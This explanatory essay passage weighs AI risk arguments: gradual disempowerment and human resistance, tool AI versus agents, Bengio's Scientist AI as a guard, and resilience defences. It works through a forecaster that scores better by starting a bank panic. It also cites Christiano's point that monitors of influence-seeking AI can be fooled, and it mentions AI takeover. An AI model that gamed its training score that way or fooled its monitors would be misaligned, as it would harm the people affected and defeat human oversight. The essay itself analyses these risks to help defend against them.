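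In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks scenarios of gradual decline treat voters and workers as onlookers, even though they outnumber owners. He​ objects that the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and omit feedback in which harm provokes resistance that reduces the harm. The Luddites, for example, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than weavers were.

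This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people quietly accept their decline. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and in the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, employers no longer need them. Protest may also become harder if governments can use AI to detect it early and can contain it without human police. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

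Voters could demand that the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Courts could enforce people's rights against such a state only if judges remained independent and people could still understand the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, a citizen might need another AI to find out what had gone wrong.

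People therefore seem likely to resist, and much more likely to succeed if they do so early, while they can still withhold something valuable. A slow process leaves time for this, and people could wait to deal with the problem until they understand it better, as suggested in the notes on the paper. However, Christiano doubts that most people would ever agree that things had gone wrong, because many would be getting richer. A country that slowed down might also fall behind its rivals. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at very different speeds, which would at least make them less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

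### Machines that only answer questions

If the danger comes from AI systems that act, developers could try building systems that only give people information. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in 2012 under the name "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to a person.

Bengio and his co-authors developed a more ambitious version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would give its answers as probabilities, to avoid sounding more certain than the evidence allowed, and it would have no goals to pursue in the world. It could also guard against agents by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed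 action would cause harm. Other software would block the action if that probability was too high.

A machine like this would fit the sceptics' picture of an AI without ambitions, but it could still do harm by being wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a program that took no action itself but predicted which hospital patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer's own checks made it look accurate, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

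Accurate answers can be dangerous too. Jedlička recalls an example from the sociologist Robert Merton, in which customers hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail and make the rumour true by rushing to take out their money.

Suppose a bank's customers all see a forecast from a trusted AI. If it gives a 5% chance of failure, they stay calm, and the chance really is 5%. If it gives 98%, they panic, and the chance really is 98%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system that aims only at accuracy has no reason to avoid the second. It may even have a reason to prefer it. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When a forecast of p is accurate, the average penalty is

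p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The penalty comes to 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0196 for the forecast that ruins the bank. Training that rewarded low penalties on published forecasts would therefore favour starting the panic, even if no one had given the system a wish to harm banks.

The effect depends on how developers train the system. A model that learns only from old records can't improve its score this way, because its forecasts can't change the past. Developers could also score a system only on forecasts that nobody had read before the event. That would remove the reward for causing panics, but the system's forecasts could still mislead people if they didn't account for how readers would react.

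*Tools want to become agents* describes asking an AI tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources its owner has. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone on the staff, so the best plan might be to put the AI in charge. The word "want" in the title is misleading, because the tool could give this advice without any desire for power if it judged its own usefulness accurately. A sensible owner could refuse, but pressure from competitors might lead an owner to accept.

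### Whether tools stay tools

The essayist Gwern thinks the competitors will usually win. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more useful than tools, partly because waiting for a person to approve and carry out each of a tool's recommendations is slow and expensive. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can learn from the results of their own actions and improve how they learn. For example, a tool that suggests fixes to a program has to wait for someone to try them, while an agent can try fifty in an afternoon and keep the one that works.

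Developments up to 2026 mostly support this prediction. Developers could have left language models as tools, but they turned them into agents and trained them on longer and longer tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says companies did this because customers wanted it. Amodei says models now do most of the programming at those companies.

Companies now compete to show how much their agents can do alone. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (May 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used one such demonstration to argue for independent evaluation.

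Agents haven't replaced tools everywhere, though. Hundreds of millions of people still use chatbots mainly to get answers, and some work has been hard to delegate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that when researchers had leading agents write scientific papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the result, such as passing a test, and tasks where it can't.

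Caution has also slowed the adoption of AI in some fields. In 2025 *AI as Normal Technology* found that organizations making high-stakes predictions about people often still used simple statistical methods, decades behind the research, largely for safety reasons. Caution may not slow adoption everywhere. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky reported in *Load-Bearing* in December 2026 that AI was rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than operators could guard against the risks.

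Gwern's argument is therefore a good guide to what companies build when nobody stops them. It is a weaker objection to using a Scientist AI as a guard, because a guard doesn't have to make more money than the agents it checks. But somebody would have to require companies to use the guard, and its checks would have to be fast enough that companies didn't look for ways around them.

### Defences that work whatever the motive

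All these dangers would be easier to survive if society could absorb more damage. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and think it should become central. Although they expect AI to keep improving quickly, they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want to rely on every model being safe.

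In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their example is the early internet, when malicious programs that spread by themselves caused billions of dollars in damage and teenagers could knock large shopping sites offline. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, releasing repairs faster and improving browsers and operating systems. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Defenders also adopted the automatic flaw-finding programs that attackers could use, and had the advantage of knowing their own systems better.

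For biological attacks, the same approach would mean screening orders for synthetic genetic material, tracking access to dangerous substances and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. A laboratory that screens its orders doesn't need to know whether a suspicious one came from a terrorist, an AI working for a terrorist or an AI acting alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer building resilience to relying on limits on who can have powerful models. They argue that such limits would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only briefly, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A single technical advance that made models cheaper to train could also defeat the whole policy. They admit that resilience is politically unattractive because it requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict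 a few AI companies. They also concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk in the meantime, because an attacker can use a new capability at once, while defenders have to change how a whole organization works.

The internet's history offers some reassurance about attacks that people can survive and learn from. It is less informative about an engineered pandemic, or a takeover by AI systems that prevent people from recovering. Resilience can make both less likely to succeed, but people would have no chance to improve the defences after a failure of that size. Many of the defences will themselves rely on AI, so the motives of those systems matter too. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano warns that systems built to catch influence-seeking AI must be sophisticated enough that the AI can't fool them, and that once people automate these systems, the same training could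 make them seek influence too.

Gradual disempowerment is even harder to defend against in this way because it works through the institutions that are supposed to provide the defence. Kapoor and colleagues think established institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. Christiano's essay suggests that a large, deliberate effort to depend less on fragile machines would help against both slow and sudden failures. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to work without its software for a week, and a water company could practise running its pumps by hand. Such precautions cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, and in the example of the two companies, the one growing at 7% would be paying for them.
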